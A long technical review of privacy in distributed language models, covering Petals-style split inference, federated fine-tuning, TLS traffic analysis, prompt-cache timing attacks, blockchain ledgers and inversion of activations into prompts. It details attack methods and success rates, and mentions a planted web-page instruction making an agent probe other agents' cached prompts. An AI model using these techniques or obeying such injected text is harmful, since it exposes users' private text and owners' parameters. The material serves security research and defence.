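# Protecting data and parameters in distributed large language models

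## What a distributed language model exposes, and why the problem is called unresolved

A large language model is a program that continues a text one piece at a time. It computes each piece using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) set during training. In a distributed large language model, several machines, often with different owners, share the work of training or running the model. Each machine holds some of the parameters (its shard) and handles some trace of the text that people enter. Its owner may therefore be able to copy parameters that someone else wanted to keep secret, or read text that its writer meant only for the model.

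People divide models mainly because large ones do not fit on one ordinary machine. BLOOM, which the research project BigScience released in 2022 for anyone to download, has 176 billion parameters and takes up 352 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) calculates that holding it would take 44 machines with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory each, or 22 machines at 8 bits per parameter. Someone with a single graphics card can keep the parameters in ordinary memory and load them onto the card layer by layer, a method called offloading, but generating one token (a word or a fragment of a word) with BLOOM then takes at least 5.5 seconds. Petals, the system that the paper introduces, produces about one token per second, but it spreads the layers over computers volunteered by strangers.

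### The path of a prompt

When a user types "It is in the spirit" into GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, a tokenizer splits the phrase into five tokens and replaces each with its number in a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, giving 1026, 318, 287, 262 and 4437. An embedding layer then looks up a vector for each number. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) gives an example in which each vector contains 1,280 numbers.

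The five vectors then pass through the model's layers in order. Each layer takes in five vectors and outputs five new ones, called activations. The activation at position i depends only on b₁, …, bᵢ, the embeddings of the tokens up to and including that position. After the last layer, a linear layer uses only the final vector to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The program picks the next token from those scores, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

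To distribute the model, its operators cut this chain between layers. A machine with layers 1 to 10, say, receives five vectors from the user's machine and sends five to the machine with layers 11 to 20. No text crosses the cut, but one vector does for every token, so the receiver knows the length of the prompt from the start. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, put the size of one vector at 24 KiB for models as large as GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 numbers of 16 bits each. Two bytes are enough to identify any token in GPT-2's vocabulary. A vector therefore has ample room for its token's identity, but only experiments can show how much of that identity survives the layers.

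During a session, each machine in the chain also stores data computed from every token so far, including the model's own answers. A layer computes each new activation partly from attention keys and values, which are vectors it derived from the earlier tokens. The machine stores these vectors because recomputing them for every new token would be slow. For a sequence of 2,048 tokens in a model of GPT-3's size, they take up 9.6 gigabytes across all 96 layers.

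### Three ways of sharing the work

In federated fine-tuning, participants keep their text and share changes to the model. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a narrower body of text, such as the letters of several hospitals that may not pool their records. A coordinating server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains its copy on its own letters and sends back an update, which is either the resulting change in the parameters or the gradient. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how to adjust each parameter to reduce the model's errors. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to participants with more text, applies the average to the model and starts another round.

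An update to the whole model is as large as the model, so participants often train an adapter instead. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method, a large weight matrix W stays fixed, and training changes only two thin matrices whose product the program adds to W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have rank 8, each participant sends 65,536 numbers for that matrix instead of 16.8 million.

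Each hospital thus holds its own text and a working copy of the model. The server receives an update from each hospital, holds the merged version and sends it back. *Distributed LLMs and Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Amini, Mia and colleagues (2025), calls federated learning privacy-preserving because raw data remain on local devices, yet in the same sentence recommends cryptographic protection for it. That protection is warranted because each hospital computed its update from the letters, and the update may carry traces of them. The arrangement is worse for the owner of a secret model, because a hospital needs the base model to train an adapter for it.

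Pipeline inference, also called split inference, runs a finished model by leaving its parameters in place and sending activations from machine to machine. In Petals, the user's machine is the client and holds the embedding layers, which make up less than 3% of BLOOM's weights. Volunteers' machines are the servers, and each holds a run of consecutive layers. The client looks up the prompt's embeddings, sends them through a chain of servers that together hold all the layers, and computes the next token from the activations that come back. No server receives token numbers, but the first server receives the embeddings. If the model is openly published, the table that maps tokens to embeddings is public too, so the first server's owner can use it to recover the prompt. The client also sends the embedding of each generated token to the first server, so its owner can recover the model's output as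 well.

The two Petals papers give the client only the embeddings, whereas Luo and colleagues describe it as also holding a few of the model's first layers. That variant would protect the user from the reverse lookup but require more memory and computation on the user's side.

Some of the features that make Petals reliable also expose more data. Volunteers switch off their machines without warning, and the stored keys and values are lost. The client therefore keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage, and if a server fails, the client sends the whole history to a replacement. A server that joins halfway through a conversation receives the activations for all of it. Servers also choose which layers to hold, following a rule meant to relieve the network's worst bottleneck, and announce their choice in a shared directory. They measure their own computing speed and report it to clients,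 which use it to look for the fastest chain of servers. Borzunov and colleagues designed these rules for volunteers who want the network to run well. A server owner who wanted to read prompts could ignore the rule for choosing layers, host the first layers and report a falsely high speed, and nothing in the routing procedure as they describe it would prevent this.

Petals also supports fine-tuning, but it divides the work differently from federated learning. The client owns whatever it trains, and the servers' parameters never change. For each batch, the client sends activations computed from its training text through the chain of servers, calculates the error itself, and sends gradients back through the same servers in reverse order. Each server returns gradients with respect to activations. The hospital in the earlier example would not need a full copy of the model, but strangers would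 receive activations computed from its letters. One lightweight fine-tuning method trains a soft prompt, a handful of artificial embeddings that the client puts before the real ones. The servers receive these like any other input, so some of what the client learns also reaches them.

Decentralised training over many owners' machines combines both kinds of traffic. A model can be trained from scratch using the same division into consecutive layers, which engineers call pipeline parallelism. Each machine passes activations forward, then receives gradients from the next machine and passes its own back to the previous one. Tensor parallelism divides the model more finely: every machine computes a slice of each layer, and all of them exchange results after every layer. This requires so much communication that operators usually confine it to a single server or a tightly connected cluster. Borzunov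 and colleagues cite five papers from 2022 and 2023 which indicate that owners of idle graphics cards can pool them to train language models at reasonable cost. Each machine in such a pool holds a shard of the model that changes at every step. If other machines train copies of the same shard on other text, it must also exchange updates with them. The first machine in the pipeline receives the training text or its embeddings. Because the model has not yet been published, each owner also holds part of a model that is not available outside the pool.

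Petals is one of several systems for inference across scattered machines. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three more: EdgeShard, which calculates the best placement of layers on small devices and cloud machines; MDI-LLM, which runs a pipeline over edge devices; and exo, which joins consumer devices as peers. According to that paper, these systems are designed for throughput and good use of hardware, and privacy is not a primary design goal in any of them. The paper itself addresses a simpler two-party case, with the user's trusted device and one untrusted cloud server.

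### Who attacks, and for what

An attacker can steal text or parameters from a distributed language model. The text consists of prompts, answers and training records. The parameters may be those of the base model or of an adapter trained on top of it. Recovering text from activations or updates is called inversion, and obtaining parameters without permission is called parameter extraction.

In most systems built so far, only the text is secret. Petals serves models that anyone may download, and its designers gave this as a reason for expecting no direct harm from it. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* that open models predominate in distributed inference because running a proprietary model this way necessarily reveals its weights to the participants. This slightly overstates the risk, since a participant with one shard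 needs more shards, or the cooperation of other participants, to assemble the model. Still, owners who value their weights have good reason to keep them off strangers' machines, so distributed networks mostly run open models, which an attacker can download in full. The attacker can then run any guess at the prompt through the same layers and compare the activations with those received from the victim. But even when the base model is public, an adapter trained on a company's private documents can be worth stealing, both for what it does and for what it may reveal about the documents.

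An honest-but-curious attacker follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives. A malicious attacker may also break the protocol, for example by sending false activations or a doctored update. In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many participants, at once or one after another, and so collects more shards or traffic than a single participant should have. Open networks like Petals are vulnerable to this because participants can add machines at any time.

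The attackers also differ in what they know. Luo and colleagues assume a black-box setting, in which a passive attacker hosts both a client and a server in the network but knows nothing about the layers held elsewhere. The attacker can submit texts through her client, collect the activations that reach her server, and learn from the resulting pairs. Luo and colleagues vary how many such queries she can make and whether she has sample text resembling the victim's. Ye and colleagues assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker has the model's full weights but sits at the far end of the chain and tries to reconstruct the prompt from a single output. A black-box attacker is easier to defend against, but the white-box assumption is the realistic one for a network that serves a public model.

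The defenses proposed for Petals against malicious servers mostly address wrong answers. In 2022 Borzunov and colleagues suggested that servers could deposit points and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each input and output, so that anyone who caught a server cheating could claim its deposit. In 2023 they proposed validators, machines that would send test requests disguised as ordinary ones and ban any server that failed. They also advised cautious clients to run the same input through separate chains and compare the results. None of these measures stops a server that returns correct activations, and so passes every test, from keeping a copy. Using several chains also weakens confidentiality, because it exposes the same text to more strangers.

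Both Petals papers, from 2022 and 2023, warn that servers holding the first layers can recover the user's input. They advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up their own isolated network. Both papers leave two possible remedies to future work: privacy-preserving hardware and secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to one another.

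### The problem as a 2024 survey put it

The description of the problem as unresolved comes from *Large language models in 6G security* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the risks of using language models in the next generation of mobile networks. Its section on swarms of autonomous agents (programs that use a language model to decide on actions and carry them out) names two threats to distributed models. Malicious servers might use the exchange of models to steal parameters or infer sensitive data. Malicious clients might extract information from the parameters or from intermediate embeddings, the activations described on the previous pages. According to the survey, how to build a distributed architecture that deals with both threats "remains largely unresolved".

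The passage mixes two arrangements. Clients and a server exchange models in federated training, and one of the two works the survey cites just beforehand is a software package for federated fine-tuning. Intermediate embeddings belong to split models. Elsewhere in the same section, "distributed LLMs" means networks of whole models that check one another's responses and offer a range of perspectives. The survey's phrase therefore covers both securing a channel between two complete models and the much harder problem of letting a stranger compute on activations without learning the text behind them.

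Nguyen and colleagues assert that the problem is unresolved but do not prove it. They report no attack on a distributed model, do not show where each existing defence fails, and do not argue that a solution must be hard. They cite one response, *A Fast, Performant, Secure Distributed Training Framework For Large Language Model* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which runs the sensitive slices of a model inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-isolated areas that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The scheme's stated aim, to keep server and client from stealing parameters and data, is nearly identical to the survey's statement of the problem. Nguyen and colleagues call the scheme promising but do not discuss it further.

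By itself, the verdict of "largely unresolved" is an informed impression from March 2024. For inference, better evidence comes from the two warnings by Petals' developers, who had every reason to report a solution if they had one. The remark about design goals in the 2026 paper on split inference is similar evidence for later systems. These sources show that the builders of working networks had put speed first, but not that the problem resists solution.

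Nguyen and colleagues end their survey with research questions, three of which are relevant here. Question 3.1 is about what strategies could strengthen secure connections among language models so that they can form effective swarms. The explanation is mostly about coordination: how to orchestrate the agents, manage them over their lifetime and keep their behaviour predictable when the underlying models are not deterministic. Question 3.2 is whether such swarms could be made more trustworthy with blockchain, a ledger that many parties keep jointly and none can secretly alter. Nguyen and colleagues concede that blockchain's own limits in security and performance are an obstacle. Question 3.3 is whether TEEs could help to secure the formation of swarms. They describe a dispute between advocates of cryptography and advocates of secure hardware, lean towards hardware because it is faster, and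 note that nobody has yet worked out a TEE design for swarms.

All three questions concern groups of complete models. They don't cover how to keep a machine from learning the text behind the activations it must process, or how to keep the owner of a shard from copying it, although the earlier passage raised both points.

A year later, Amini and colleagues give a more technical list of research needs for private distributed models. It begins with tools already used in older work on decentralised learning: homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting them; multi-party computation; secure aggregation, which shows a server the sum of the participants' updates but no individual update; and differential privacy, which adds noise to set a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a system releases. They ask for versions of these tools that are efficient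 at the scale of language models. They also want private inference for weak devices, TEEs that work with graphics processors and other accelerators, and encryption that adapts to the state of the network. For federated training, they ask for secure methods that work when participants send their updates at different times, and for ways to detect malicious participants in real time. They describe the protection of federated transfer learning, where participants apply knowledge from one task or domain to another, as an open challenge.

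The surveys agree on TEEs and on little else. The 2024 survey devotes a research question to blockchain, but the 2025 survey does not list it among its privacy needs. Cryptographic methods come first in the 2025 list, but appear in the 2024 research questions only as one side of a dispute. The largest difference is that Amini and colleagues discuss privacy only in terms of confidential data and do not mention model theft, one of the two threats that the 2024 survey says an architecture should prevent. To ease memory demands, they recommend dividing a model among "multiple trusted devices", but the problem of protecting data and parameters does not arise on devices that can be trusted.

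Their list makes the 2024 verdict more precise. By their account, the tools exist, but not in a form efficient enough for a model with billions of parameters. One can test this claim by measuring each method's overhead.

### Four questions for any defence

Neither survey states what a solution would have to achieve, so it helps to ask what each proposal hides, from whom, under what assumption, and what drawbacks it has.

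Privacy claims often cover less than they seem to. Federated training keeps the hospitals' letters off the server but gives every hospital the model. A method may hide a prompt but reveal its length, or protect the prompt but expose the generated answer to the first server. The base model and the adapter need separate entries because they may belong to different people.

A message can also be protected from one party and exposed to another. Encrypting the connection between two machines protects the activations from an eavesdropper but not from the receiving machine, which has to decrypt them to compute with them. A protocol proven secure against honest-but-curious parties may fail against a malicious one. Data split between two servers so that neither reveals anything alone may be fully exposed if the servers' owners collude or if one person owns both.

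How a defence can fail depends on what it assumes. Some methods assume that a long-studied mathematical problem is hard, others that certain parties will not collude, and others that a chip prevents its owner from reading its protected contents, as the manufacturer claims. A method that disguises activations may depend on the attacker not knowing the weights, but in a network that serves a public model, the attacker already knows them.

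Protection can require extra time, network traffic and special hardware, and it reduces accuracy where a method adds noise. The figures for Petals give a baseline without protection. With 14 servers in Europe and North America, Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM at 0.83 tokens per second, against a theoretical best of 0.18 for offloading, which loads the model from ordinary memory. Delay slows such a network most. On 12 simulated servers with connections of 100 megabits per second, the speed fell from 1.24 to 0.57 tokens per second when they raised the round-trip time from under 5 milliseconds to 100. Every new token has to travel through the whole chain before the next can start, so a defence that adds exchanges between distant machines within each layer adds their delay to every token. If a defence slows the network to less than a fifth of its speed, the user would do as well, on these figures,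 to use offloading and send no data to anyone.

The isolated network recommended in the Petals papers is itself a defence, so the four questions apply to it. It hides the text, and also the weights if the group has a private model. It hides them only from outsiders, and it assumes that all members are trustworthy and keep their machines secure. It adds no computation, but the group must supply its own hardware, whereas Petals was designed to use strangers' spare machines.

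## What encrypted links and shared ledgers protect

A distributed model's activations and updates often cross the public internet, where an internet provider, a government or the operator of a café's wireless network can copy them. The usual protection is Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also secures web pages. TLS lets two machines that share no secret in advance agree on an encryption key, and it lets at least one of them prove its identity.

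### How two machines set up an encrypted channel

Suppose machine A holds layers 1 to 10 of a model and sends activations to machine B, which holds layers 11 to 20. They first agree on a protocol version and ciphers. In the classic form of key agreement, both know a large prime number p and a smaller number g. A picks a secret random number a and sends the remainder of gᵃ divided by p, and B does the same with its own secret number b. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder again, so both get the remainder of gᵃᵇ divided by p. An eavesdropper sees the two transmitted numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to compute the shared number from them on an ordinary computer.

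A cannot yet verify whose machine is at the other end. An attacker on the route could carry out one exchange with A and another with B, then read everything while passing it along. To prevent this, B sends a certificate in which a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to B. B also signs the messages exchanged so far with the matching private key. An attacker who has substituted their own number in the exchange cannot produce that signature. On the web, usually only the server identifies itself, but in a distributed model both machines should, because otherwise B cannot verify whose activations it is processing.

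Both machines then derive encryption keys from the shared number. A divides its data into records, encrypts each one and adds an authentication tag, a short code computed from the contents and the record's place in the sequence. If anyone alters, reorders or repeats a record, the tag does not match and B ends the connection. This protection adds little overhead. A 24 KiB activation vector from a model of GPT-3's size fills two records, and TLS 1.3, the current version, adds about 22 bytes to each.

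B still has to decrypt the records, because its layers multiply the numbers in the vectors by their weights, and that calculation gives meaningless results on numbers encrypted with an ordinary cipher. B's owner can then copy the activations from its memory. Encrypted links between graphics processors have the same limit, since they protect data on the cable but not in the chips at either end. A certificate doesn't help here either, because it ties a machine to a key and a name, and someone running a Sybil attack can obtain a valid one for every machine.

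### What packet sizes and timing reveal

TLS hides the contents of a record but not its length. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, describes the size of the encrypted data as that of the original plus a small constant. Chat services usually stream a reply in pieces of one or a few tokens, so an eavesdropper who subtracts the constant learns how many characters each piece contains.

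In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) turned such sequences of lengths back into text. Millions of grammatical sentences can fit one sequence, so they trained a language model to translate lengths into likely sentences, gave it the preceding sentences as context and tuned it on the target assistant's writing style. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Their targets included ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

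Cloudflare, a network company that also serves language models, responded by adding a random-length string to each streamed token. Other services send several tokens in one packet, which hides the individual lengths. McDonald and Bar Or asked whether the pattern of sizes and pauses would still reveal the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the encrypted replies and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. They held back 20 of the 100 phrasings to test the classifiers.

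Each classifier's score was the area under its precision-recall curve, which reaches 100% when the classifier finds every target conversation without a false alarm. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The lowest score, for a model from Amazon, was 71.2%. Packet sizes alone were usually enough to identify the target conversations, while timing alone gave much weaker results for most models.

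In the paper's most alarming projection, McDonald and Bar Or estimate that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20% of them on 17 models without any false alarms. But they had at most 11,716 innocent conversations per model. Even if none of these caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 4,000, and at that rate false alarms would outnumber the conversations found. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. The experiment establishes that topics leak, but it is less certain that a government could pick out rare conversations from a whole country's traffic.

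They also tested three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini. Random padding lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%, grouping tokens in fives from 98.2% to 94.8%, and inserting fake packets from 98.1% to 93.3%. The fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. The countermeasures were unusually weak on GPT-4o mini. For most other models tested, grouping tokens in fives removed most of the risk. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never replied. All the paper's results predate these fixes.

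Padding helps only if it stays in place until the reply reaches the user. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven common ways of deploying a language model and found full defences in only one, the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic host themselves. Many other companies build their own chatbots on a vendor's model. Their software unpacks the padded or grouped reply and streams it to the user token by token, which restores the leak on the connection to the user.

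To exploit this, Zhang and colleagues first queried the target application as ordinary users and stored the conversations with their traffic patterns. Given a victim's traffic, their program retrieves the most similar examples and uses a language model to write a conversation that fits the observed lengths. It then sends this guess to the application, compares the resulting traffic with the victim's and revises the guess. On medical and legal applications, it recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. They counted an attack as successful if the text reached 50% semantic similarity to the original, even if the wording differed. They also built their medical prompts from structured records in a standard form, which made them easier to guess than free conversation.

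*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) covers more kinds of leak, though only for small open models on a laboratory server. The team recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models, and their classifier identified the model from encrypted traffic alone with 97.7% accuracy. Using only the encrypted replies, it also sorted prompts it had not been trained on into six categories, such as summarising or writing code, with 67.4% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The attacker had to know all the candidate models and categories in advance. Identifying a model this way does not reveal any of its parameters.

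These accuracies are for streamed text and do not apply directly to links that carry activations. In Petals, every token's vector has the same size, so an eavesdropper can count the tokens in the prompt and the reply but learns nothing about the length of each word. The token count alone can be informative. McDonald and Bar Or cite work by Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, who inferred the target language of a translation from the number of output tokens, which they estimated from the total response time.

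### What a shared cache reveals to other customers

A cache shared between customers can also leak information about their prompts to someone with no access to the network. A machine can reuse the attention keys and values it stored for one prompt when another begins with the same tokens. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports the time to the first token of the reply for a model of 7 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100 graphics card. It was 149.6 milliseconds when the machine had to process a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, and 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was in the cache. A customer can therefore send a guess and learn from a fast answer that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

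Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 for prompt caches shared between customers. One account sent 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 of the second account's response times with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million audits. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache among all customers. At least five providers made changes afterwards. They also inferred from the audit that an OpenAI embedding model was decoder-only, which OpenAI had not published. Only a decoder-only model, in which each token depends solely on earlier ones, can reuse the opening of a prompt when the rest differs.

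How much an attacker can read depends on how finely the cache matches prompts. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) demonstrated an attack on caches that match token by token. The attacker tries candidates for the next token until a response comes back fast, then moves on to the following token. As a defence, the paper recommends sharing only blocks of several tokens. The widely used serving program vLLM now matches blocks of 16 by default, so an attacker who knows nothing about the text would have to guess 16 tokens at once from about 10⁸³ possibilities. But Addagada points out that many business prompts follow a template. If the only unknown is an eight-digit account number, 10⁸ possibilities remain, and checking whether one particular account is in the cache takes a single request.

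Such checks are less reliable in practice than these counts suggest. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the signal's strength depends on the length of the shared opening, model size, system load and hardware. Addagada reports that an earlier attack, InputSnatch, extracted the disease from 62% of structured medical prompts under realistic limits on time and requests, but the symptom description from only 13.5%.

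Providers now generally confine a cache to one account or organisation, but intermediaries can undo this. OpenRouter is a relay that forwards its customers' requests to many providers, by default under its own credentials, so a provider sees a single customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) ran tests in November and December 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that contacted OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks directly. Through OpenRouter's default mode, it detected sharing at all three, though in only 4.8% of requests at OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys.

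In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) traced the fault through the relays' software. None of the five open-source relays they ran gave each customer separate credentials by default, and all five exposed cached prompts across customers when credentials were shared. Attackers didn't need to time responses, because providers report how many input tokens came from the cache. On OpenRouter, Sun and colleagues found cache sharing across accounts for 12 of 28 model listings, which carried 33.7% of the volume in their sample. Reading unknown text was much harder than confirming a guess. On one route they recovered eight consecutive positions of a planted secret, 16 bits in all. They propose that relays attach an unforgeable label for each customer to the private part of a prompt and leave public openings shared, which they estimate would raise costs by 1.7 to 2.5%.

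A cache confined to one account can still leak, because an account may have many users. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, identified another request's prompt among eight candidates in 28% of trials within one account, against 12.5% by chance. Their defence keeps the cache shared but calculates when the first token would have appeared without the cached opening and holds it until about then. Under full load on two machines, it kept 98.4% of the throughput of unprotected sharing, compared with 94.5% when they separated accounts. The defence works only where customers cannot detect the load that others put on the system. Sun and Xiao found no sign that customers could do so at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

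These defences all assume an honest provider. In a network like Petals, the owner of a server can read the cached attention keys and values directly. If servers began to reuse this cache between clients to save computation, other clients could probe it too.

### Messages between agents

Agents are exposed to both kinds of leak. When several work on one task, each sends a stream of requests to a model. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded 2,838 such executions and tried to identify which of ten kinds of task the agents were doing, such as clinical reasoning or contract analysis. Using traffic from a single agent, they were right 66.5% of the time when the agents all communicated with one another and 78% when a central planner coordinated them, compared with 10% by chance. Accuracy was 52% when a classifier was trained on one arrangement and tested on the other, so an attacker needs to know roughly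 how the group is organised to reach the higher figures. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) used the traffic between a user and an agent to identify the agent.

Agents also make cache attacks easier. Sun and colleagues collected 17 public instruction texts from the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all were longer than 1,024 tokens, enough to meet common minimum lengths for caching. An attacker can start each guess with a copy of such a text and vary only what follows. Sun and Xiao warn that, because no person reviews the requests agents send, a malicious instruction hidden in a web page could make an agent probe the prompts of its company's other agents and pass on what it finds. TLS does not prevent this, because the agent is a legitimate party to the connection.

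### What a blockchain adds

Every machine in a blockchain stores a full copy of the ledger. Each block of records includes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the previous block, and this hash changes completely if anyone alters that block's contents. To falsify an old entry, an attacker would have to rebuild every later block and get the other participants to accept the result.

The case for using a shared ledger with language models is mostly about trust among contributors. *BC4LLM* (2023) proposes recording the training text, the training process and the generated content on a blockchain, so that people can check where each came from. Gong (2023), in *Dynamic Large Language Models on Blockchains*, proposes training and running the models on a blockchain and letting them keep learning from what users type. Nguyen and colleagues add that a ledger can support payments and reputation scores for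 those who supply data or computing power. These are real needs in a network of strangers. A signed record of who sent which update, which no single operator could quietly rewrite, could help trace a poisoned model to its source. However, *Blockchain for Large Language Model Security and Safety* (2024) noted that the literature still lacked straightforward systems for tracking data.

None of this keeps text or parameters secret. Anything stored on a blockchain in readable form is open to every machine with a copy, though Gong lists this transparency as a virtue. Putting hospitals' updates on such a ledger would expose them to all participants, whereas ordinary federated training shows them to one server. *Federated TrustChain* (2024) combines a blockchain with unlearning, the removal of a record's influence from a trained model. Permanence is a drawback here, because if the original update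 is on the ledger, it stays there after the model has unlearned it.

*Blockchain Meets LLMs* (2024) describes schemes that use homomorphic encryption to protect data stored on a ledger. The encryption provides the secrecy and would do the same in an ordinary database. Another option is to store only a hash on the ledger and keep the data elsewhere. But if the data are easy to guess, as with a template containing one account number, anyone can hash the candidates and look for a match, unless the owner mixed in a secret random value before hashing.

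Size and delay limit what a ledger can hold. A participant with a connection of 100 megabits per second would need nearly eight hours to receive a full update to BLOOM, and 100 participants would store 35 terabytes in total for it. Practical designs therefore have to keep the model off the chain and can record a 32-byte hash of it instead. Participants must also agree on each block, which takes time. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and Petals could generate about 500 tokens in that time. Ledgers run by a closed group of known members are faster, but waiting for agreement on every token would still slow a model that runs across distant machines.

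A ledger can show which machine received which shard and when. If the machine's owner later copies the shard to another disk, the machine sends no message, so the ledger has no record of the copy.

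## Recovering prompts from activations

Sending activation vectors instead of words gives a prompt very little privacy from the owner of a machine partway along the chain, though designers of split inference have often treated it as a safeguard. Several research teams have turned activations back into prompts, in many cases almost word for word.

### Why activations reveal tokens

An activation depends on every token up to its own position, but the token at that position has by far the most influence. Luo and colleagues compared the sentence "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat. After the first layer of GPT-2 and of Llama-3.2, a small model from Meta, the activations differed greatly at the fourth position, where the words differ. At the four later positions they differed only slightly, although each of those activations also depends on the changed word.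 Luo and colleagues summarise this as

eᵢ = g(tᵢ) + ε(t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where eᵢ is the activation at position i, g(tᵢ) is a large part determined by the token itself, and ε is a small shift caused by the tokens before it. A likely reason is that each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so the token's original vector remains part of the sum.

Activations of the same token form a cluster. When Luo and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through Llama-3.2 and plotted the activations for "the", "and", "one" and "which", each word's activations fell in their own region, regardless of the preceding text. In later layers the clusters spread out and begin to overlap.

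According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that no two different prompts give the same sequence of last-layer activations in a decoder-only model, under mild conditions that GPT-2 meets. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) adds that the result holds "almost surely", meaning that exceptions have probability zero.

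It follows that the activations contain all the information in the prompt, and that any prompt that reproduces them exactly is the right one. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between the activations of different prompts, so rounding or added noise could hide the difference. It also gives no method for finding the prompt, and it is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know the weights and so can't run the layers.

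An attacker who knows the model's parameters can slowly recover a prompt one token at a time. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, far too many to try. But the first activation depends only on the first token, so the attacker can try all 50,257 tokens there, keep the one that matches, and move on to the second position. Ten tokens then take at most about 500,000 attempts. SipIt, the attack that Nikolaou and colleagues built on their theorem, works in the same order and uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran it on GPT-2's last-layer activations for 100 short prompts, it recovered every prompt exactly, at 0.65 seconds per token.

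### Attacks without the weights

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the black-box attacker has to get her training data from her own queries. She pairs each activation the queries produce with the token at its position and trains a classifier on the pairs. The classifier is a small neural network that takes one activation and picks a token from the vocabulary. Because it treats each position separately, long prompts are no harder to recover than short ones, and a mistake at one position doesn't cause mistakes at others.

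Luo and colleagues studied three attackers with different resources. They attacked GPT-2, Llama-3.2, Phi-3.5 and the bidirectional model BERT. The best-equipped attacker has unlimited queries and sample text from the same source as the victim's prompts. About 200 examples of each token were enough for this attacker to train a classifier that identified more than 90% of tokens at every layer tested.

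Another attacker also has unlimited queries, but her sample text is of a different kind from the victim's. A classifier trained on Wikipedia text identified 98% of tokens in other Wikipedia text from activations deep inside GPT-2, but only 61% in a collection of questions, because about a quarter of the tokens in the questions were missing from its training text. The attacker therefore submits 256 random sequences ending in each missing token and adds the resulting activations to her training set, which typically raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Luo and colleagues report overall accuracy above 90%, but on prompts containing names, dates and other personal details, it ranged from 81% to 98% and was lowest after the last layer. Even after that layer, the attack on Llama-3.2 recovered a person's full name and a complete date.

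The weakest attacker has no sample text and can afford few queries. With the smallest budget, she submits each token in the vocabulary once, in random order, to get one reference activation for each. She then labels the victim's activations that are clearly closest to one reference activation, and trains a classifier on these and the reference activations. An ordinary language model fills each remaining gap by choosing from the five most likely candidates. For Phi-3.5, this attack requires querying 32,064 tokens, which would have cost 8 cents at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o in late 2024. By comparison, filling the gaps in a mismatched training set would have cost 183 dollars.

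Luo and colleagues say this attacker's accuracy is typically above 50%, but it falls steeply with depth. On Wikipedia text with the smallest budget, the attacker recovered 92% of tokens from the activations entering Phi-3.5's second layer, 40% from those entering the eighteenth and 14% from those leaving the last. Sixteen queries per token raised the 14% to 31%. Luo and colleagues consider accuracy above 40% enough to convey a prompt's main ideas.

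None of these models has more than 3.8 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues also saw clusters in an 80-layer version of Llama and expect their attacks to work on it, but they didn't run them. The attacks may work less well on other models. The classifier recovered only 43% of tokens when Fan and Wang tried it on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The choice of training text may explain part of the difference, because the method depends heavily on it.

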